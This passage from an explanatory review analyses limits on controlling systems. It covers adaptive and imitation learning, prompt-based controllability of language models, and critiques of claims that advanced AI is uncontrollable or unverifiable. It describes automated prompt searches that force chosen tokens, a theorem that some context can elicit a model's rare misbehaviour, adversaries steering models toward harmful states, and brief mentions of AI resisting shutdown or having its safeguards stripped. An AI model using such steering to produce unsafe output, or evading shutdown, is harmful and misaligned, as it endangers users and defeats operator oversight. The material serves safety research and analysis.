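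Zeng and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where the learner knew everything except that one number. The amount of data needed to stabilise the system in 90% of runs grew exponentially with the length of the chain. However, their theorem concerns only the number of observations and assumes the experiment continues even when the state becomes dangerous. A deviation that grows by a factor of 3.2 at each step is a million times its original size after 12 steps, so a real machine would fail long before it had collected a million observations. The theorem also applies only to learners that settle on one fixed linear rule, which excludes controllers that keep adapting.

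A system that responds too strongly to its inputs can be as much of a problem as one that responds too weakly. In a chain of integrators, small inputs and noise accumulate from one variable to the next. Tsiamis and colleagues study the regret of a controller that learns while it runs, meaning how much worse it performs in total than the best controller for the known system. Every experiment on such a chain adds heavily to the regret, which for some systems grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

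These are worst cases within a class, but difficulty also varies between individual systems. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the extra cost of a controller designed from recorded data that must also work for systems very close to the true one. The bound is larger if the system has a high cost even when its equations are known, or if inputs and noise barely move it, and it is inversely proportional to the amount of data. In the paper's simplest example, a single variable x becomes (1 − γ)x + γu plus noise, where u is the input. As γ approaches zero, the input loses its effect while x becomes nearly unstable, and the bound grows without limit.

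### Learning by imitation

A controller can avoid experimenting by copying an expert. In imitation learning, the learner trains a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, to reproduce the expert's recorded actions. This might seem safe if the system is stable and the expert's actions keep it stable.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation learning can fail badly even when the expert and the system are smooth, deterministic and exponentially stable, meaning that small disturbances die out exponentially fast. They construct a family of problems that meet these conditions, in which the learned policy's error when it runs exceeds the smallest error achievable on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for every learning algorithm that outputs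 a smooth policy with simple randomness.

In a simplified example, a drone flies along a straight line, and any sideways deviation z halves at each step on its own. The expert never deviates, so z is zero in every recording, and the data contain no examples of how to respond when it isn't. If the learned policy happens to add a push of +z, its error on the recordings is zero, but z grows by half at each step, and a deviation of 1 mm becomes more than 3 m after 20 steps. A cautious learner could avoid this here by never reacting to z, but in the problems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, no smooth and simple policy avoids the exponential growth in every case.

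They contrast this with imitating discrete choices, such as the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model produces, where errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. A learner can copy a discrete choice exactly, and while it does so, it stays in states the expert has visited. If it has a 0.01% chance of choosing differently at each step, it has at least a 99% chance of making no mistake in 100 steps. A learned motor command almost never matches the expert's exactly, so the state starts to deviate at once.

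The theorem's conditions suggest collecting data in which the expert recovers from small deviations. In the drone example, a few recordings with z slightly off zero would show that a push of +z is wrong. The theorem also assumes that the learner cannot run its policy and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, so allowing this is another option.

The alternative is a more complex policy. Many robot policies choose a short sequence of actions and carry it out before looking at the state again. In a stable system, deviations can shrink during the sequence because the policy isn't reacting to them. Allowing more complicated randomness does not fully solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a smooth policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, either its error still grows exponentially or it falls more slowly with additional data than the error on the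 expert's states does. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

### Which assumptions hold for robots and software agents

The assumptions that Rohrs and colleagues made are the easiest to meet in practice, because every robot has fast dynamics that its model leaves out and faces persistent disturbances. An adaptive controller for a robot therefore needs one of the repairs, whatever its stability proof assumes.

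The Xie-Guo threshold assumes that the unknown function can be anything that satisfies the slope bound, whereas engineers usually know the form of a robot's equations and lack only a few numbers, such as the weight of an object it has picked up. Frequent measurement also makes the problem easier. If deviations grow at a rate of at most 10 per second and the robot measures its state 1,000 times a second, the slope per step is about 1.01. This is far below the threshold of 2.914, although it might still be too high for a completely unknown system with 1,000 components.

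The theorem's impossibility result still holds for controllers with weak motors or noisy sensors, because these only make the task harder. Its positive result does not carry over as easily, because it allows unlimited input and requires only that the state stay bounded. In the example with L = 2, a first jump of 10 could spread the states over a range of 53, which is too wide for balancing a stick. The positive result also requires an input for every component of the state, whereas a cart and pole has one input and four state variables.

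Whether the exponential lower bounds on data matter depends on how a robot is built. In an arm with a motor in every joint, force changes velocity and velocity changes position. The arm's controllability index is therefore 2, so learning to stabilise it needn't take exponentially many observations. A flexible arm or a row of trailers driven from one end is more like the hard chain. But Tsiamis and colleagues prove their bound on stabilisation only for links that weaken the signal, and leave open whether it holds for stronger ones.

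Most of these theorems don't apply directly to software agents that write text or code. They describe the state by numbers and assume that similar states respond similarly, but changing one character can stop a program from working. The lower bound for imitation also doesn't apply to agents that copy an expert's tokens, though a single wrong token can still do a lot of damage.

Software agents can also often train in a copy of their environment and restart after a failure. This makes each observation much easier and safer to collect, though it doesn't reduce the number they need. Robots can also train in a simulator, but one built from the designer's model leaves out the fast dynamics that made the adaptive controllers studied by Rohrs and colleagues unstable.

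## Steering a language model through its input

Before designing a controller, a control engineer asks which states the system's inputs could produce. This question is more basic than the theorems about feedback and learning, and it applies to language models even though those theorems rarely apply to text. A language model's input is usually a prompt.

### Tokens as state, input and output

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as a control system whose state is the sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the controller adds a token or the model generates one, and the output is the last few tokens. They assume the model always generates its most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output.

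An output is reachable from a starting text if some input makes the model generate it without the controller writing it directly. The reachable set is the set of all such outputs. A model is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text.

Controllability differs from following instructions because the input doesn't have to resemble a request for the output. For example, a model that always answered "no" when asked for "yes" and "yes" when asked for "no" would be controllable on those two answers, even though it would never do as asked.

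No model with a limited context window (the maximum length of its token sequence) is controllable in the strict sense. Each input leads to only one output, so the reachable outputs can't outnumber the inputs. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, inputs of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs. Longer inputs can reach more, but the input and the output share the window, so outputs that fill more than half of it can't all be reachable. Researchers therefore study smaller sets of outputs, such as single tokens.

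### What a short input can change

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for one self-attention layer. At each position, such a layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one per token. Suppose the starting text is fixed and the controller adds k tokens. Let F be the average over the fixed tokens alone and g their total weight. If the added tokens have vectors v₁, …, v_k and weights w₁, …, w_k, the layer's output is

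(gF + w₁v₁ + … + w_kv_k) / (g + w₁ + … + w_k)

For this to equal a target vector, the parts of the numerator that are perpendicular to the target must cancel out. If no added token can have a weight above w or a vector longer than v, the target is unreachable whenever the perpendicular part of F is longer than

k w v / g

For example, if 100 fixed tokens each have weight 1, the perpendicular part of F has length v, and w is 7.4, the controller needs at least 14 tokens. But weights grow exponentially with the attention score, so raising the highest possible score from 2 to 10 raises w from 7.4 to about 22,000 and lowers the bound to one token. The theorem also concerns an exact vector in one layer, whereas a model outputs a token if it has the highest probability after many layers. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any particular token is out of reach for a whole model.

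*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that a language model may lack the capacity to predict every token. This limit could arise in the final step, where the model scores each token by multiplying its final vector with a vector for that token. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0, 0). The fourth always scores 0, and the other three scores always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or higher. No input can therefore give the fourth token a higher score than all the others. Real models use vectors with far more components, which makes it easier for every token to be able to get the highest score.

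*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that modern transformers can produce any final vector if the controller can directly set the vectors that represent the input. This matters for someone who runs the model on their own computer, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary users, who can only choose tokens from a fixed list.

Bhargava and colleagues used an automated search to look for up to ten tokens that, when placed in front of a short Wikipedia passage, would make a model generate a chosen next token. They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

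| Chosen next token | How often the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The one that actually follows in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model considers most likely | At least 85% |
| Any token, chosen evenly across the model's ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after the controller added four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens in the last row that the search reached, the model's original ranking had little effect on how many added tokens were needed. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that an output is unreachable. A failed search is also weak evidence, because a better search might succeed. The true percentages could therefore be higher. The experiments covered only single tokens, not whole answers.

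### Conditions for controlling a conversation

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) calls a language model controllable only if a user can bring about a chosen result almost surely. Reachability is not enough, because a model that picks tokens at random can produce any sentence with some tiny probability. The paper considers only meaningful sentences, roughly those that someone might have posted on the internet, and treats sentences with the same meaning as equivalent.

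In one model of a conversation, the user and the language model take turns adding tokens, and the user wants to determine the last ℓ tokens. The user can do this only if, for any most recent ℓ − 2 tokens and any next token, some earlier text makes the model produce that next token. A much stronger condition is sufficient, namely that changing one particular token, with the rest of the text fixed, can make the model produce every possible next token, with a different choice of that token for each next token.

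Real models are unlikely to meet the second condition literally, since changing one word in a long text often leaves the next word the same. Soatto and colleagues postulate that a similar one-to-one relation effectively holds between meanings, and from this they conclude that language models are controllable. They call this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and consider it infeasible to test with current experiments. Their own experiments tested whether models can judge the meaning of a sentence, not whether users can control the models.

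### Testing controllability by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), Apple's toolkit for measuring controllability, treats the model as a black box, so it needs no such postulate. It measures one attribute of the output, such as its length, and divides the possible values into N categories. It then draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution and records which categories occur.

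The number of runs needed follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, except that the probability of missing at least one of N categories can be up to N times that of missing a particular one. With confidence 1 − δ, the toolkit finds every category with probability p or more if the number of runs is at least N and at least

ln(N/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

For two categories, a threshold of p = 1% and 95% confidence, it takes 368 runs, whatever the size of the model.

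To measure controllability, the toolkit repeats this for many starting texts and keeps the categories that occurred for all of them. The aim is to find categories that at least a share 1 − α of all starting texts can reach. Wrongly included categories have a total weight below ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of starting texts is at least

ln(1/(εδ)) / ln(1/(1 − α))

With α = 10% and ε = δ = 5%, this comes to 57 starting texts. If there are ten categories with p = 1%, and each reachable set must be 99.9% reliable, the whole test takes about 52,000 dialogues and has an overall confidence of just under 90%.

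Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models on simple requests. The table gives the share of the requested range that each model could reach from at least 90% of starting texts, after five examples and up to five turns of dialogue.

| Request | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a given level of formality | Not all | All | All |
| An odd or an even number | Not all | All | Not all |
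| A sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Without examples, none of the three models could reach every level of formality within five turns. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but on a scale from 0 to 1, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over to other settings.

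SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it was not controllable on this task. For example, a model that never produces an odd number after 15% of starting texts, but otherwise always obeys, would answer 92.5% of all requests correctly if half were for odd numbers. It would still fail the 90% requirement for odd numbers, because it can produce them after only 85% of starting texts. Two image generators showed the opposite pattern. They could reach every level of colour saturation, but their results had almost no correlation with the level requested.

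Feedback helped only sometimes. When the user asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B's first attempt scored 12.27% and its second, after one correction, scored 25.24%. When the user asked for 96.31%, the model's first four attempts all scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, although the user told it each time that the text was too formal. All four were within the test's tolerance of ten percentage points, but the corrections hardly moved them closer to the target.

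The guarantee depends on the chosen distribution of inputs and does not cover any category rarer than p. If one input in a million produces an unsafe answer, 368 runs will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that input can use it every time. Lowering p to one in a million would take about 3.7 million runs. Searches like those of Bhargava and colleagues can find such inputs faster, but finding none does not guarantee that none exist.

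Some researchers study control inside the model instead. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measures how strongly each token influences all later outputs in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) studies reachability in a simplified transformer that represents its tokens only by their mean and covariance.

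### Making rare behaviour likely

Training a model to be harmless often makes unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that some context can then make the behaviour likely, provided that the model's probability distribution over texts decomposes in a certain way:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

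Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The theorem requires P₋ to misbehave on average after every possible context. It also requires the two components to remain distinguishable by at least an amount β per sentence, however long the text gets. If both conditions hold, there is a context of about

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the next sentence is, on average, within ε of being as bad as the theorem assumes P₋ to be.

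The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Having the model generate n answers and choosing the best adds ln(n)/β sentences. The theorem does not apply if α is zero.

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the theorem's restrictions come almost entirely from the conditions on those parts. Consider a model that misbehaves in 1% of its sentences, chosen independently of the context, so that no context makes misbehaviour more likely. This model has no suitable P₋. If a component with weight α always misbehaved, the whole model would produce a run of bad sentences of any length with probability at least α. But this model produces a hundred in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ and a thousand with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which eventually falls below any fixed α > 0 as the run gets longer. The theorem therefore covers behaviour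 that tends to persist once it has started, not all behaviour that is rare but possible.

Such persistence is plausible because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. Wolf and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract the components from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to misbehave and used it in place of P₋. Given suitable contexts, the original model became more and more like the copy within a few sentences. This supports the predicted effect, but a model could imitate its context without containing a fixed ill-behaved component.

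The experiments also use the original model to stand for both P₊ and the whole mixture. It remains clearly distinguishable from the copy in the first role but converges to the copy in the second. This difference may come from text formatting, but it makes the estimates of β hard to interpret.

In the theorem, context changes the weights of the components by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models learn from context this way. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, a Bayesian learner's prediction for the next toss must equal the average of its predictions for later ones. They found that language models violate this requirement, which makes it less natural to picture a model as a set of fixed characters whose weights change with the evidence. The result doesn't refute the theorem, because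 Bayes' rule holds automatically for any mixture and the components may depend on the order of the text.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a definite behaviour score. The theorem also requires the model to give an answer. It does not cover a separate filter that can replace every bad answer with a refusal, though such a filter may make mistakes.

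### Operators and everyone else

The definition of controllability doesn't specify who supplies the input. Cheng and colleagues treat a larger controllable set as better, which makes sense for formality. But if the categories are "safe" and "unsafe", a perfect score means that inputs of the tested kind can make the model unsafe from most starting texts. Soatto and colleagues likewise conclude that a designer can steer a controllable model away from harmful states and a skilled adversary can steer it towards them.

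The operator's instructions usually enter the same sequence of tokens as everyone else's text, so one can treat them as the fixed text and the user as the controller. The bound for self-attention then limits what a user can do with k tokens, and it becomes stricter as the fixed text gets longer, because g grows. Wolf and colleagues also find that the length of context sufficient to cause misbehaviour grows in proportion to the length of the operator's instructions. A shorter context might work too, so this result doesn't prove that long instructions protect the model.

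Input can also come from people or systems outside the conversation. In the AISI tests described earlier, agents found and used instructions that a previous agent had left behind.

Soatto and colleagues describe the conflict as a game. The adversary tries to reach a harmful state in as few turns as possible. The designer adds a second input to delay this, while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. They don't expect a computationally tractable solution for current models. They also argue that a model has to be trained on harmful text to recognise and avoid it. This conflicts with the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, who suggest that such text could be the source of the ill-behaved component.

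An operator can also control a model in ways that users usually can't. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods besides prompts: editing the model's parameters and intervening on its activations, the numbers it computes internally. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a barrier function, similar to the certificate for the pendulum, to steer the activations towards a region learned from examples of safe and unsafe text. It offers no worst-case guarantee, because finite data can't cover every possible text, and activations that look safe can still lead to unsafe text. The pendulum's designer, by contrast, could define the unsafe states exactly, as a range of angles and speeds.

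## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled at all

Each limit so far applies to a stated class of systems and methods. Some writers go further and argue that no method can control advanced AI or verify that it is safe. They often start from the same theorems, but this broader claim may not follow from them. A proof that no method works for every system doesn't show that no method works for the system we build. The writers may also require certainty where a small risk would be acceptable.

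### Unsolvable sub-problems

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem. He collects impossibility results from many fields and argues that a solution to AI control would contradict several of them.

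The principle is correct, but it applies only if controlling an AI requires solving those sub-problems in their unsolvable form. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but a programmer doesn't need one to know that a loop that counts to ten will halt.

Several of Yampolskiy's examples come from control theory. One is that some systems, such as two identical brooms balanced on one cart, have states that no input can bring about. Not every system has this problem, and engineers can often change those that do.

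Another argument uses the good regulator theorem, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But in their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and that a sufficiently good one need not be optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a comfortable temperature without a model of the weather.

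Ashby also showed that a regulator that reacts only to errors can't be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing to react to. The thermostat, for example, can't switch the heating on until the room has cooled slightly. Imperfect control of this kind can still be useful.

Ashby's law of requisite variety comes closer to supporting Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI can't be controlled. A regulator with only a few possible responses can't cancel out a large variety of disturbances. However, the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Switching off a machine can break this assumption, since it may lead to the same safe outcome whatever the machine was about to do. Switching off doesn't help with an unstable system that needs constant correction, or with a machine that can prevent people from switching it off.

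Yampolskiy deliberately studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He points out that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. But a proof that it can't be controlled wouldn't show that simpler systems can't be. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between to future work.

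### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy also tries to prove directly that no form of control is completely safe. He distinguishes four forms, using the example of a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
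- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has concluded that exercise would be good for them.

He argues against explicit control by imagining that the AI is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so it isn't under complete control in either case.

The paradox of ordering an AI to disobey proves only that no agent can follow every order that someone could put into words. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. The paradox also disappears if the AI accepts only a limited set of orders, just as a car with only a brake and an accelerator can't receive the order to disobey.

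The argument against delegated control is less formal. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values differed from ours, and that any difference in values makes us unsafe. But an adviser with the same values can still be useful if it has more information. For example, a navigation app that warns of a traffic jam serves the driver's own goal of arriving early. Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes and doesn't give a separate proof for them.

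He accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, but he considers this insufficient because, where humanity's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The argument depends mostly on this standard, which is hard to defend. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten chance, even though neither is zero. If only complete certainty counts as control, the conclusion is true but gives little information about how large the risk is.

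He also quotes a more practical argument from other writers. Even if someone builds an AI and proves it safe, another person could copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. The original proof wouldn't protect anyone from that version. The argument assumes that somebody can copy the program and that nobody can stop the altered version from spreading. It shows that controlling one system doesn't amount to controlling every system, but not that the original is uncontrollable.

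### What the survey marks as proved

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey in the peer-reviewed journal *ACM Computing Surveys* is useful because it records whether each result has a proof. Its main table marks 31 of its 44 entries as proved, five as proved without full rigour and seven as unproved. The remaining entry, on whether humans can understand an AI's decisions, has a proved version and an unproved one.

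Most of the fully proved entries are general theorems about logic, learning, voting or control. The entries that concern advanced AI directly have a weaker record:

| Claim | Mechanism | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence | Deduction | Proved |
| No method can verify all software and intelligent agents | Deduction | Proved |
| No learner can overcome corrupted rewards without further assumptions | Induction | Proved |
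| Nobody can predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Induction | Not fully rigorous, and depends on what "superhuman" means |
| Humanity cannot safely control a superior AI | Deduction | Not fully rigorous, and only under "degenerate conditions" |
| Nobody can reliably interrupt an intelligent agent | Deduction | Unproved, except under limited assumptions |
| No explanation of some AI decisions is both fully accurate and comprehensible | Deduction | Unproved, and treats an explanation as a proof |

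Even the proved results establish little about any particular system. The containment result, a theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues, covers arbitrary programs and leaves open whether restricted ones can be contained. The result on corrupted rewards is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that simplifying assumptions and enough cross-checks on the reward can avoid it.

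The survey's own new results also depend heavily on their premises. One result is that if someone accidentally duplicates an agent, neither copy can perfectly control the other. The proof assumes that each copy cares only about itself and that both want the same scarce resource. According to the survey, the copies could cooperate if the agent instead valued the success of all its copies and they could recognise each other.

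Brcic and Yampolskiy regard the deductive results as the most damaging for AI safety, because these results rule out 100% guarantees. They also say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and that the limits become much less strict once some uncertainty is allowed. Their conclusion is much more moderate than that of Yampolskiy's earlier paper, and they leave open how much certainty is enough.

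### Machines that evolve

The systems theorist Forrest Landry developed an argument based on selection rather than computability. It concerns machinery that has become self-sufficient, meaning it learns, repairs itself and makes its own parts without human help. Some components will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them survive or get copied, and these will become more common. Landry argues that this selection will eventually override whatever values the designers gave the machinery.

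The central step compares selection with control. A controller has to detect an effect, predict its consequences and correct it, all with limited sensors and computing power. Selection has no such limits, since any physical effect that helps a component persist can contribute to it. Landry and his supporters conclude that no controller can keep up with selection. They add that machines benefit from conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and very little water or oxygen, so the machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

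The first part of the argument is plausible, because if machines copy themselves with variations, some variants will spread better than others, and a designer can't foresee all of them. But a controller doesn't have to track every effect to limit the harmful ones. Suppose each of five copies of a program has a 1% chance of suffering a particular error, independently of the others. A majority vote among them will then be wrong only about once in 100,000 times, whatever caused the errors. Selection depends on variations that get passed on, and error correction like this can make those rare.

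Supporters of the argument reply that such safeguards work for machines whose functions stay the same, whereas a learning system keeps acquiring functions that its safeguards weren't designed for. This is a serious difficulty, and five copies that learn the same harmful behaviour no longer fail independently. The outcome still depends on how quickly harmful variants appear, how fast they spread and how well the safeguards detect them. Supporters show that there would be pressure towards harmful changes, but they assume, without estimating these rates, that it must overcome the safeguards.

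The argument also sets no time limit, so "eventually" could mean decades or millions of years. It doesn't apply to AI systems that depend on people to run their power stations and chip factories. If the argument is right, it is a reason not to build self-sufficient machinery, but it doesn't prove that today's systems are uncontrollable.

### Five barriers in *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes the most sweeping mathematical claims, arguing that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour. According to Yao, teaching a machine to be safe requires examples that cover all the rules, and nobody can produce these without first listing the rules.

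The last step is wrong, because judging an example is easier than stating the rule behind it. Most people couldn't write a program that recognises cats, but they can tell whether a photograph shows one, so they can label thousands of photographs for a machine to learn from. The machine may still generalise badly to new cases, but that risk doesn't make the approach contradictory.

Yao supports the paradox with five "pillars", which he describes as independent proofs. The first is that safe networks make up a set of measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights. In this argument, each network has a safety margin that varies continuously with its weights. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below the required level. This contradicts the margin's continuity, which implies that a margin above the required level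 stays above it under every sufficiently small change.

A network with one unit is enough for a counterexample:

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the network is safe if its output never exceeds 10. Then every choice of w and b between −5 and 5 is safe. These choices fill a square, so the set of safe choices has nonzero area.

Yao's own experiment is also evidence against his argument. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies took up no volume, he would almost certainly have found none. Safe policies may well be rare among random ones, but training finds networks that can recognise a cat, which are also rare among random networks.

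Another of his theorems states that training will almost never reach a safe network. It assumes as an axiom that the set of safe networks is too thin for a typical path to hit. But training doesn't follow a typical path. It moves towards lower error, so it can reach even a thin set, just as a ball in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point although a point has no volume. Part of the statistical pillar also assumes that the safe set has measure zero, so the pillars are not independent.

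The computational argument has a sounder basis. Yao proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, much like the result for ReLU networks. He says that the difficulty remains when some errors are allowed, and that high-stakes systems need error rates of at most one in a billion. But for a policy with m input bits, the proof covers only permitted error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. It therefore covers a rate of one in a billion only for policies with at most 29 input bits, which have no more than about 540 million possible inputs, few enough for a tester to try them all.

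Yao responds to such criticism by arguing that average error rates offer little reassurance if a capable system searches for rare cases in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests alone, but the argument doesn't follow from the theorem. Whether a given system searches for such cases is an empirical question.

Yao supports the other pillars mostly with assertions. He correctly notes that a system would need more than a million real-world samples to be likely to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster, but developers can also simulate disasters, as Waymo did with fatal crashes. He claims that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, without estimating either amount. He also claims that improving a system's capabilities generally makes it less safe, because capability requires broad patterns and safety requires sharp exceptions.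 This may happen in some cases, but he doesn't derive it from a model of training.

In one counting argument, he assumes that only one function of the input is safe, for example the one that always outputs 0. With ten inputs, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible functions. But the function that always outputs 0 is also the easiest to program, so being rare doesn't make a function hard to find.

Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can make safe. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses is a counterexample. It would be useless in practice, but the theorem doesn't require the resulting policy to be useful.

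### A trilemma for certificates

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), another single-author preprint, argues more narrowly that no checker can be sound, complete and polynomial-time all at once. Any two of these properties are possible together.

The first half of the argument is that a sound and complete checker can't be fast. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, it follows from Rice's theorem, though Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not such systems. This half is well founded, but it concerns a checker that must handle every network.

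The second half is supposed to hold even if NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. A fast checker can test only a limited number of inputs, and an unsafe system might behave exactly like a safe one on all of them. Testers face the same problem, and it applies to any checker that can only run the system. But if NP-complete problems were easy, a fast checker that could also read the network's weights could verify any ReLU network against a specification made of linear inequalities, and it would be both sound and complete.

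In Agarwal's own example, a system outputs 1 if its input x is greater than a number θ, and 0 otherwise, where x and θ are between 0 and 1. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that can read θ knows immediately whether the system is aligned. A checker that can't read θ could test x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's proof that many tests would still leave a large gap works only because it sets the limit for alignment after the checker has chosen its tests. In practice, a checker would have the specification before choosing its tests.

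Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bounds proved this for up to 49% of the region but failed from 64% upwards. The failures are more likely due to the crudeness of interval bounds than to the trilemma, which Agarwal says they confirm. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a complete verifier could settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs.

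The title also overstates the result. A sound, fast checker can still certify some systems for all inputs, such as a network that ignores its input and always gives the same harmless answer. The useful question is whether it can certify systems that people want to use. Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the disputed half of the argument, is that anyone who claims a system is safe should say which inputs and which specification the claim covers, what error rate it allows, and what it leaves out.

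### Building systems that can be verified

Most of these theorems don't apply to a checker that has to work only for systems designed to be verified. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme based on this idea, called Guaranteed Safe AI. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have made a similar proposal.

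If the verifier can't find a proof, the operators don't use the system, so they will reject some safe systems. The difficult part is then making the world model accurate, because a proof based on a wrong model guarantees nothing.

Critics consider this problem decisive. Supporters have suggested, for example, a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from, and a map of about one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

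The critics also point to the Perseverance Mars lander. NASA's engineers used formal verification on its software, and the proof covered errors in the program. It didn't cover hardware faults such as a broken transistor, or show that the landing would succeed. Even a proof about hardware would leave open whether a particular machine matches the one the proof describes, so someone would have to inspect it.

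Defenders of the programme reply that many useful guarantees are much narrower. A synthesiser could be built that provably never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which requires comparing sequences but not simulating a body. A chip could be designed to stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date.

A world model can also be imprecise, as long as it is conservative. If a robot's motor can't drive it faster than 1 m/s, the robot can't drive itself more than 60 m in a minute, whatever its software does. Proving this doesn't require predicting the robot's path. The proof still relies on facts about the motor, but an engineer can measure those.

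This reply answers the claim that proofs can't establish anything useful about physical machines. It doesn't show that a synthesiser could be proved unable to make anything harmful, since a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list. A general-purpose assistant's effects depend on what people do with its answers, so it has no obvious equivalent of the motor's top speed.

The verifier is another limit, because current tools can only handle networks far smaller than leading language models. For now, the programme is more promising for the equipment around a powerful AI, such as the synthesiser or the robot's motor controller, than for the AI itself. A guarantee about the equipment could hold even if nobody understood the AI, as long as the AI couldn't get around the equipment.

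## What the results share and where they differ

Each limit covered so far applies to a certain class of systems, comes from a shortage of one resource, and disappears if one can drop a particular assumption.

| Limit | Field | Systems it covers | What runs out | Assumption to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide safety for every program | Formal methods | Programs with unlimited memory | Computation, however much there is | The checker must always give a verdict |
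| Verifying a network can take exponential time | Formal methods | ReLU networks of any size | Computation | The checker must settle every network |
| Passing n tests shows only a failure rate below about 3/n | Statistics | Any fixed system | Data | Test results are the only evidence |
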